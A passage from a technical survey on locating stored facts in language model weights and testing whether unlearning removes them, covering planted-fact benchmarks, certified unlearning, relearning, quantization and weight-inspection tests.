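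The percentages are accuracies after the removal. In OPT and Bloom the damage was quite selective, while GPT-NeoX also lost many of the capitals.

These removals silence a whole relation, so they provide little evidence about how many weights any one fact needs. They may also work by stopping the model from processing the question. A model that can no longer process "CEO" would fail on every company even if it still associated each one with the right person. Testing the model on capitals can't detect this, because those questions don't mention chief executives. A better control would test the same associations without using the word, for instance by naming the person and asking which company they run.

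## Testing the measures on facts planted in known weights

Tracing, ablation and masks often point to different components for the same fact, and it is impossible to tell which is right without knowing where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. They could not tell whether tracing had pointed to the wrong layers or whether the choice of layer didn't matter.

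*LACUNA* points out that it is circular to treat the components chosen by a trusted attribution method as the right answer and score other methods against them, because the score measures only agreement between the methods. If two methods both favour neurons that are active on almost every prompt, they could agree perfectly on which neurons store a fact about the Eiffel Tower without either having found anything specific to it.

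Planting a fact in known weights avoids the circularity. The experimenter chooses some weights, trains only those weights to teach the model a new fact, and then tests whether a method can find them. The old model did not know the fact and all other weights stay the same, so whatever made the difference must be in the chosen weights.

### New sentences in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, using four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tried five ways of finding the neurons:

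- *Activations* ranks neurons by how active they are, multiplied by the size of their outgoing weights.
- *Integrated gradients* is the attribution method behind "knowledge neurons".
- *Zero-Out* sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures the damage.
- *Slimming* trains a mask that keeps the text available using as few neurons as possible.
- *Hard Concrete* does the same but pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

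The two masks look for a small sufficient set, whereas the masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained look for an erasing set.

A second benchmark tests the same methods on text that models memorised during ordinary pretraining. Nobody knows where that text is stored, so Chang and colleagues set the neurons each method selected to zero and measured how much of the text the model could still predict. The table shows results from both benchmarks. The recall columns give the range across models for sentences planted in 0.1% of neurons. The deletion columns give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting 0.5% of neurons in GPT-2 XL to zero.

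| Method | Recall when naming 0.1% of neurons | Recall when naming 0.5% | Deletion: target text | Deletion: other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46–56% | 68–94% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 35–59% | 70–94% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out (three models) | 14–54% | 27–91% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14–54% | 30–85% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 8–34% | 31–60% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
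| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every method did far better than chance. But 0.1% of neurons is about as many as the experimenters planted, so when that many were selected, roughly half were wrong even with Hard Concrete.

Testing neurons one at a time (Zero-Out) was much less reliable than training a mask (Hard Concrete). In one model, Zero-Out found 54% of the planted neurons and Hard Concrete found 56%. In two others, Zero-Out found only 14% and 17%, while Hard Concrete found about 48%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training a mask evaluates many neurons together. The result could arise because neurons compensate for one another or because their individual contributions are too small to stand out.

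Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, but this holds only on average. When sentences were planted in 0.1% of neurons, the Activations method found more of those neurons than integrated gradients did in two of the four models, regardless of how many neurons the methods selected.

The recall figures may also understate how well the methods work. Fine-tuning can change a neuron's weights even if the model doesn't need that neuron to reproduce the sentence. A method that leaves out such a neuron is correct, but its recall score falls. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that recall rose when they planted sentences in fewer neurons, since fewer of them were likely to be unnecessary.

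### Neurons that several texts share

Removing the neurons found for one text often damaged others. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete chose lowered accuracy on the target text by 57.7 points and on other memorised texts by 14.7. The damage was worst for related texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address harmed other addresses, and there was similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible.

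Either the methods fail to isolate the neurons specific to one text, or the model uses the same neurons for several related texts (entanglement). The tests with planted sentences cannot distinguish these explanations, because each copy of the model contained only one planted sentence. An experimenter would need to plant two related texts in separate neurons of the same model and check whether a method looking for one text's neurons also selects the other's.

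Chang and colleagues also tested how the memorised text was spread over layers. They used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL, either across 47 layers or all from one. Removing neurons across many layers damaged the target text more than removing them from any single layer except layer 1, where removal also badly damaged other texts. This is evidence that text the model reproduces word for word is spread over layers, but Chang and colleagues distinguish such text from a fact that can be expressed in many ways.

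### Unlearning inside and outside the planted region

Knowing where a fact is stored should make it easier to remove without damaging other knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They tried to make the models forget 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors.

They first let three attribution methods choose where to unlearn. Each method selected 10% of the MLP neurons' *value vectors*, which are the neurons' lists of outgoing weights. Changing randomly chosen vectors instead gave at least as good a balance between forgetting and retention. The attribution methods might have chosen badly, or the location might not matter. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues planted the answers themselves:

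1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the 90% of questions it should keep.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining questions.
3. They chose another 10% at random from the other value vectors.
4. They ran the same unlearning method twice on the model from step 2, changing only the planted vectors in one run and only the other 10% in the other.

Their main measure builds on *extraction strength*, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer before it can complete the rest. For each run, they blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. The area under this curve summarises the trade-off, so the result does not depend on when unlearning stopped. They also compared how well the models forgot at the point where general usefulness fell to 95% of its original level.

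Knowing the right location gave no clear advantage. With an unlearning objective called NPO, the area under the curve in Llama was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others. In OLMo, it was 0.639 and 0.638. Across two models, four unlearning objectives and two measures, the planted vectors did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values do not prove that the two conditions are equal, but the differences in area were also small, averaging at most 0.018 for any model and objective. A repeat with synthetic personal records gave a similar result (p = 0.44).

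Lee and colleagues then tried a more direct form of unlearning, in case ordinary objectives were not making use of the location. They trained Llama to match the output of every MLP block in the model from step 1, which had never seen the answers to be forgotten. Changing only the unplanted vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones.

In the runs that changed only unplanted vectors, the model stopped giving the answers because those changes counteracted the planted vectors, which stayed the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. Their measures support this for the model's outputs, but the researchers did not test whether the answers would be easier to recover when the planted vectors were left unchanged.

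### Scoring where the edits fall

To test recovery, *LACUNA* planted synthetic personal profiles in two models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. It divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of the individual weights, scattered at random through most of the network. When a training example contained a profile, only the weights assigned to that profile's group could change. Ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general ability, could change any weight.

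Three of the groups supplied profiles to forget and three supplied profiles to keep, so the target weights were 15% of those available for planting. The researchers used only profiles that the model had memorised, and tested e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers separately.

*LACUNA* measured *localisation precision* with AUC (area under the curve). Each weight gets a score, such as how far unlearning moved it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight has a higher score than a randomly chosen unplanted one, with ties counting as half. Suppose unlearning moves two planted weights by 5 and 2, and two unplanted weights by 3 and 1. The planted weight moved further in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the edits do not favour the planted weights. *LACUNA* tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported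 each method's best result.

For e-mail addresses in the 1B model, the results were:

| Unlearning method | How it chooses weights | AUC | Answer tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | edits MLP matrices in layers chosen in advance | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | uses gradients to choose modules | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | can change any weight | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | receives the true mask | 0.915 | 1.6% |

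OracleGrad's high AUC is expected, since it could edit only planted weights. Its AUC is probably below 1 because some of those weights did not change. If scores depended only on whether a weight had changed, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that 83% of the planted weights had changed.

The low scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex need careful interpretation because the planted weights were scattered evenly, with about the same share in every layer and module. A method that selects whole modules therefore cannot beat chance through its choice of modules. Looking only inside the selected modules did not improve the scores either, so the methods could not pick out scattered weights. The test does not show whether they could find a fact concentrated in a few modules.

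The researchers then fine-tuned each altered model on other personal data and prompted it 200 times to see which supposedly forgotten profiles it would reveal. OracleGrad leaked the fewest e-mail addresses, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. *LACUNA* concludes that precise edits are linked to real erasure.

For the numerical fields, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did. Its AUC in the 1B model was almost the same for every field (0.515 or 0.516), so localisation precision cannot explain why it fell behind on e-mail addresses but not on numbers. Incomplete forgetting might explain the difference, because before the extra fine-tuning SimNPO's model still produced 17.7% of the e-mail tokens correctly, compared with 1.7% for phone numbers and 0.9% for licence numbers.

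### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the right place, while *LACUNA* found a large one. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Planted material | answers about invented authors | synthetic personal data |
| Unit | MLP value vectors | individual weights |
| Share holding the material to forget | 10% of value vectors | 15% of weights available for planting |
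| Compared with | the same method in an equally large random region | other unlearning methods |
| Recovery after further fine-tuning | not tested | tested |

The most important difference is that *LACUNA* did not report a control run of OracleGrad on a random mask of equal size. OracleGrad also used a different objective from SimNPO. OracleGrad's objective raises the loss on data to forget and lowers it on data to keep. Its advantage could therefore come from the location of the weights it changed, from the objective, or from changing only 15% of the weights.

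In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field. OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. OracleGrad may have done less damage because it edited the right weights, or just because it edited only a fixed 15% of them. Both of Lee and colleagues' runs changed only 10% of the value vectors, so neither had the advantage of a more limited edit.

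Location could matter for recovery even if it doesn't matter for the immediate trade-off, so the results may still be compatible. Suppose a planted component adds 2 to an answer's score. An experimenter can cancel this by reducing the component's contribution to zero or by making another component subtract 2. The two edits have the same effect on the output, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. After the second edit, later training might bring the answer back by weakening the component that subtracts 2. After the first, the planted component has no contribution left to uncover.

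Work on confining knowledge during pretraining gives this some support. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model so that text labelled as biology could change only a dedicated set of weights, which they then zeroed. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its original performance, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million. But the two models also had different training histories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the knowledge was stored either.

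The missing experiment is to run one unlearning objective in the planted region and in a random region of equal size, stop both runs at the same level of forgetting, and fine-tune both models in the same way. A difference in recovery would show that location itself matters.

### What planting cannot show about ordinary facts

Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% or 10% of the weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained without that restriction. They chose 10% partly because it let the model learn almost as well as training all its weights did. In *LACUNA*, the restriction caused the models to memorise fewer profiles than they did when training could change every weight. Testing only the memorised profiles may favour those that are easiest to store in a small, scattered set of weights.

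The type of material also matters. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. The repeated stories were ordinary text in one version and included strings of random tokens in the other. Removing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients was highly effective against the random strings. It was much less effective against the ordinary stories and did more damage to the model's general ability.

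Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent tends to store natural text using features the model needs for other purposes. A licence number is more like a random string than the location of the Eiffel Tower is, so a method that can isolate planted licence numbers may fail on facts connected to much else in the model.

Even when training controls which weights change, those weights and the rest can depend on each other. Ghosal and colleagues tried training one set of neurons on repeated stories and another on all other text. As training went on, removing the story neurons increasingly harmed performance on new text, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. *LACUNA* let ordinary text change every weight, so its unplanted weights may likewise have come to rely on the planted ones. The planted weights are not a sufficient set, because the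 model still needs the other weights to read the question and produce an answer.

For the same reason, a planted region does not give the true spread of a fact. It limits which weights training could change, but recall may need only some of those weights, along with many older ones. The region also does not show how many backups the fact has, because a scattered region might contain one long route, several short ones or a mixture.

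Planting also works only with facts the model hasn't already learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to confine hazardous biology knowledge to removable parts of an already pretrained model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after those parts were removed. The masking had kept new examples out of the original weights but hadn't removed the knowledge already there. An experimenter can therefore plant the location of an invented tower, but training the model again on the Eiffel Tower's location won't by itself move that fact into chosen weights.

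### A joint test of tracing, ablation and masks

A better validation would plant facts with different known structures in the same type of model, then apply all the measures to them. The facts should concern invented subjects but use ordinary relations, such as a fictional tower in a real city, and the untrained model should fail to recall them under any wording.

The experimenter first chooses two separate regions of the network, A and B. Training only A plants the fact in one region. To plant two copies, the experimenter trains A with B fixed at its original values, separately trains B with A fixed at its original values, and then combines the changes. To make recall depend on both regions, the experimenter trains them together and penalises the model whenever it can recall the fact with either region restored to its original values.

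The experimenter can check each structure by resetting regions to those original values:

| Planted structure | Reset A | Reset B | Reset both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | lost | recalled | lost |
| One copy in each | recalled | recalled | lost |
| A and B needed together | lost | lost | lost |

Resetting is a better check than zeroing because it removes only what planting added, while zeroing also removes whatever those weights did before. The check is necessary because two changes that work separately may interfere when combined. Resetting smaller parts of each region would then show how much of each region is necessary for recall.

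With the structures confirmed, the procedure would be:

1. Run causal tracing, ablation curves and parameter masks on the same facts and wordings, without telling the people running them where the facts are.
2. Measure how well each method's ranking finds the planted regions, using AUC.
3. Compare each method's estimates of spread and redundancy with the structures confirmed by resetting.
4. Repeat the tests with random regions of equal size in the same layers, and with facts learned when training could change every weight.

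The regions should consist of whole neurons or blocks, since tracing usually scores blocks and layers. Tracing could score a low AUC because it picks out an earlier layer that recall also needs. In that case, the low AUC would count only against the claim that tracing shows where the fact is stored.

The ablation code also needs checking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a faulty way of removing attention heads from GPT-2 small with a corrected one. The effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

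No published study appears to have run all three kinds of measure on the same planted facts. Chang and colleagues came closest. They tested single-neuron ablation and trained masks on the same planted sentences, but did not use causal tracing or draw ablation curves for them. *LACUNA* did not run causal tracing either, and relied on earlier findings to choose the layers for AlphaEdit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to contain known circuits and prevented other components from affecting the output, which gives a stricter reference than planting alone. However, those models test methods for finding algorithms rather than stored facts.

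*LACUNA*'s models and masks are public, but they would not suit the full comparison because each layer contains about the same share of planted weights. A ranking of layers would score close to chance even if tracing worked perfectly.

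## Which measures count as evidence that a fact has been removed

When a model stops answering "Paris", its weights may have lost the fact, or only one way of retrieving it. Someone who reports that a fact is gone could mean any of three things:

- *Silenced:* the model no longer states the fact when asked.
- *Unrecovered:* none of a listed set of tests brings the fact back.
- *Removed:* the weights carry no more information about the fact than those of a model never trained on it.

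Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true year were 1949, the training texts would say so, and training would produce different weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge. It removes this fact only if the weights would afterwards be the same whichever year was right, apart from the randomness of training:

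I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the right answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the answer is one of two equally likely years, I is between 0 and 1 bit.

This definition suits only facts that can't be inferred from other facts. A model that had never read where the Eiffel Tower stands could probably work it out from texts about the Paris World's Fair of 1889. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites a similar case, in which models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels could still infer much about them from sources such as Wikipedia. So a model may still state a fact even when particular documents no longer influence it.

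A system can also appear to have forgotten facts that it still stores. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a system that drafts every answer with the original model and rejects a draft if that model assigns it a much higher probability than an unlearned model does. On a benchmark of invented authors, the system forgets about as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, even though it still contains the original model with every fact intact.

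### Certified unlearning

The strongest evidence of removal would be a proof. *Certified unlearning* requires the unlearned model to be almost indistinguishable from one produced without the unwanted data. In the definition given by *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the reference model comes from an algorithm that sees only the data to keep. Training is random, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set S of possible models,

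P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same mixture of models. Suppose instead that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, and that the reference algorithm produces a model that answers "Paris" in 10% of runs. Unlearning may then produce such a model in at most about 11.2% of runs. The same limit applies to any other test, including tests that nobody has invented yet, because the models that give a particular result form a set S.

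Such proofs are easiest when the training loss is convex, because training then always heads for the same lowest value. The loss of a neural network is not convex, which *SoK* (2026) calls a key barrier to certification. Newer methods try to get past this barrier by fine-tuning with random noise. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that a guarantee that holds for any starting weights cannot also promise good performance in fewer steps than retraining needs. If it could, a developer could start from random weights and get a good model in fewer steps, but that would itself be retraining.

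*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) argues that any security proof for unlearning after training must also depend on the algorithm that trained the model. Most practical methods for language models take a few gradient steps using the unwanted data and a sample of other text. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that certified methods typically need more than this.

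Differential privacy can also provide a guarantee, by adding noise during training to limit the influence of each example. But according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the noise makes large language models less useful, and a model trained without it cannot be given the guarantee later.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) concludes that the existing guarantees do not transfer to full-parameter language models. No published method appears to certify that an ordinary large language model has lost a fact. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a more practical certification that compares the distribution of a chosen test score instead of the whole model. This guarantee covers only what the score can detect, so it supports a claim that the fact was not recovered, but not that it was removed.

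### What tracing, ablation, masks and routes can establish

Without a certificate, an experimenter has to rely on tests. The measurements made before unlearning mostly help to plan it:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing finds a peak | a place to start searching | whether the weights there store the fact |
| The ablation curve stays flat | a warning that backups may exist | where the backups are |
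| The ablation curve falls steeply | recall depends on the tested components | routes used by other kinds of question |
| A mask stops recall | one way to silence the fact | whether the zeroed weights held it |
| A route still works after unlearning | the fact is not removed | how many other routes remain |
| No route works after unlearning | the fact is unrecovered by this search | every route outside the search |

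Causal tracing is hard to repeat after unlearning because it needs a clean run in which the model gives the right answer. An experimenter could copy activations from the original model into the altered one, but if the right answer returned, this would show only that the later layers can still extract it. The original trace may also be out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the components important for a task moved during training. Attention components moved much more than MLP components, so a map of the MLP layers that look up a fact may stay accurate for longer than a map of the heads that extract it.

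An ablation curve can indicate that a proposed deletion is too small. A count of separate routes can too, if the hitting rule holds. A mask is weaker evidence about how a fact is stored, because very different masks can suppress the same facts.

A surviving route to the fact is the only result in the table that can settle whether the fact was removed, and it can only show that the fact is still there. If the altered model produces "Paris" without being given the answer, the information must have come from its weights. The experimenter still needs to rule out a lucky guess by running the same search for wrong cities and for facts the model never learned.

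Yang and Yeung show that a model can pass output tests while its weights still store the facts being tested. In models that had learned a set of invented facts, they subtracted 10 from the logits of the right answers, which left the facts stored in the weights intact. The altered models passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. In those cases, the penalty happened to bring the answers close to the level of a model that had never seen the facts.

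### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test fine-tunes the altered model briefly and measures how much of the missing knowledge returns. Retraining on the Eiffel Tower's location would simply teach it again, so Deeb and Roger retrained on other facts:

1. They chose facts that give almost no help in guessing one another and unlearned all of them.
2. They split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
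3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups, or 628 facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining 157.

Retraining the model on 628 of the facts may restore the others if unlearning trained it not to output the whole class, but should not restore them if the weights no longer contain them.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raised the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third was RMU, which disrupts the model's activations when it reads about an unwanted topic. To avoid testing only one format, they unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. Their main measure was

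recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The tests covered the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU and a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that kept accuracy on other questions within 5% of its original level. Retraining still brought back many of the event years when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to 25%.

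The result was different on the fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years that the model had learned during an extra round of fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. The rate cannot be expected to fall to zero, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 90%, for example, guessing would give a recovery rate of 28%. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birth years. It reached at most 31.2% on the test group, so learning the retraining facts helped little with guessing the others.

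An error in the dataset had hidden this difference. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the first version contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned facts. After the correction, retraining no longer seemed to recover them, while the results for the other three datasets stayed the same. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a benchmark that first teaches a model invented facts by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

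They also checked whether the test could find facts they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Deeb and Roger say that passing this test does not guarantee that the facts were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing it for 628 facts might not restore the rest, so the model could pass without having lost any of them.

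Guo and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare places to edit, after changing the sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits to components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters, but some of the information could still be recovered after the lookup-layer edits.

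The retraining test was uninformative on their other datasets. When they edited every basketball player, retraining on half of them led the model to answer "basketball" for the rest, which would be expected even if the original facts were gone. On CounterFact, retraining brought back almost nothing regardless of which part of the network they had edited, so the test could not distinguish between the places they had edited.

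### How quickly the knowledge returns

Another kind of relearning test retrains the model on the unwanted material itself and measures how long the model takes to relearn it. The test needs a control model that never learned the material, since any capable model will learn it eventually.

Shilov and colleagues had such controls in their December 2025 experiment on confining biology to weights that they then deleted. The standard unlearning method in their comparison was RMU, and two further models learned from filtered Wikipedia text. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then trained every model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything:

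| Model | Steps to regain the baseline loss |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 |
| Weak data filter | 325 |
| Strict data filter | 350 |
| Biology confined, then deleted | 350 |

RMU had evidently left much of the knowledge in place. The confined model needed as many steps to relearn biology as a model that had never seen the biology articles, which is close to what removal requires. But the deletion also made it slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had equal general performance, the later part of its relearning resembled that of the weakly filtered model. The models were small, and the experiment measured loss on a whole subject rather than recall of single facts.

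Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a number that takes the whole course of relearning into account:

delay = sum over training steps of (loss at that step − loss of a fully trained model)

The delay is the sum of the successive excess losses, so if these are 2, 1, 0.5 and zero, the delay is 3.5. A large delay can mean either that the model has to learn the material from scratch or that its weights have become hard to train. Tran and Woo's own unlearning method adds noise to the weights partly to increase the delay, so a large delay alone doesn't show which has happened. Their theoretical bounds assume a convex loss.

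Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had altered to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Slow relearning under one group of settings is therefore weak evidence that a fact has been removed.

### Reading what remains in the weights

Inspecting the weights can reveal knowledge that a model no longer uses. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for "concept vectors", parameter vectors that encode a particular concept. They translate each vector into the words it makes more likely, which for an Eiffel Tower vector might include "Paris" and "iron". Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains hundreds of these vectors from two open models.

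Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to recover it. This result shows that the vectors affect what the model can recall, and don't just resemble the concept.

An intact concept vector is good evidence that a fact has not been removed, but a damaged one is much weaker evidence of removal, because the search for vectors may have missed another copy. Lee and colleagues cancelled planted knowledge by changing other weights, so a model may not state a fact even if the fact's vector is intact.

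Activations can also retain an answer that the model no longer gives. Guo and colleagues trained probes to identify athletes' sports from activations, using athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied the probes to athletes whose facts they had edited. After edits to components found by causal tracing, the probes could still identify the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes identified the original sport less often than after edits to any other choice of components. This supports the researchers' view that causal tracing tends to miss the lookup stage.

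### Recovery after rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer possible values so that it needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this alone could bring back unlearned knowledge. Unlearning often changes each weight so little that the original and altered values round to the same number.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance between neighbouring values in N-bit quantization as the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1). Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.43 to 0.41. With 4 bits the distance is 0.1, so both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. With 8 bits it is 0.00625, so they round to about 0.431 and 0.413, and most of the change survives.

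Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, using a benchmark of news articles. Before rounding, unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the unwanted articles. After rounding to 4 bits, they had about 54%. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the unlearning works only within a narrow range of weight values, so small shifts undo it. Rounding also restored some of the knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. With one method, the score for the unwanted articles rose from 27.1 to 50.9, and the score for articles the model was supposed to remember rose from 23.1 to 45.8.

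Rounding does not always bring back unlearned material. In some of Abitante and colleagues' results for the same model and news benchmark, rounding lowered the score for unwanted articles or hardly changed it. In some of these cases, unlearning had achieved little, so there was little to restore.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method whose unlearning largely survives 4-bit rounding. After rounding, the unlearned model's score for knowledge of the unwanted news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a model retrained without those articles and rounded in the same way. Zero is the wrong target for this score because a model can answer some questions about articles it was never trained on, as the retrained model did.

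If rounding an unlearned model's weights brings a fact back, the weights still held information about it. If the fact doesn't return, the unlearning may have removed it, or may only have suppressed it with weight changes too large for rounding to undo.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

Removal is defined by comparison with a model never trained on the fact, so the most direct test is to train such a model. Yang and Yeung did this with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on invented facts, some to be removed later and others to be kept, then trained a reference model the same way without the facts to be removed.

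Retraining turned out to be an imprecise standard. Repeating it could shift the loss on a single fact by 0.93 nats (natural-logarithm units) in a typical model family, a 2.5-fold difference in probability, and by 2.92 nats in the least consistent family. An unlearned model cannot reasonably be expected to match one retrained model more closely than two retrained models match each other.

The choice of wording mattered even more. Some unlearned models looked acceptably close to the reference when tested on the wordings used in training, but they had only lost the ability to complete those sentences and still held the facts. On new wordings, their loss on the right answers was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which means they gave the right answers about 17 times the probability.

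Yang and Yeung also developed a test that does not need a reference model. It checks whether a model scores better on the facts to be forgotten than on similar invented facts it was never trained on. The test rejected the model that retained the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44. But passing was weak evidence of equivalence, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed could be shown to score the same on the forgotten and invented facts, within the usual variation from retraining.

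The test also needs enough unseen facts. With m forgotten facts and n unseen ones, there are C(m + n, m) ways to choose which m facts rank highest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 / C(m + n, m). With four of each, the minimum is 1/70. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time, which required a p-value of 1/400 or lower, so the test could not have rejected any of them however much they remembered. With 16 unseen facts, the minimum fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models. For a single forgotten fact, the minimum is 1 / (n + 1), so even one test at the 5% level needs at least 19 unseen facts.

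This approach fails if the forgotten facts are easy to infer. On the benchmark of invented authors, the official retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the answers left out of its training, but about 8 on the unseen control questions. The test rejected every unlearned model because none could reach as high a loss on the answers as on the controls.

### Entanglement and the cost of forgetting

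A fact can also disappear because unlearning has damaged the whole model. The expected damage depends partly on entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this by training six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. They used Shilov and colleagues' method to confine biology to certain weights, but did not remove those weights afterwards. The share of training steps that used the method ranged from none to all. The more steps used it, the more the models' activations for biology differed from those for other subjects.

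Wybitul and colleagues then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to knowledge of other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the least entangled models suffered roughly a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. With the third, the damage was about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped. The training procedure may have changed more than entanglement, as they acknowledge, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout. The comparison measured how much forgetting damaged other knowledge, not whether the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights.

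### A worked audit of one fact

The following audit uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer has mixed 300 facts into a model's pretraining data. Each fact places a fictional tower in one of 20 real cities, chosen at random, so no fact helps in guessing another. The developer now wants the model to forget 200 of these facts, including "The Velmar Tower is in Porto", and to keep the other 100. The developer also writes 99 control facts in the same way and never trains the model on them.

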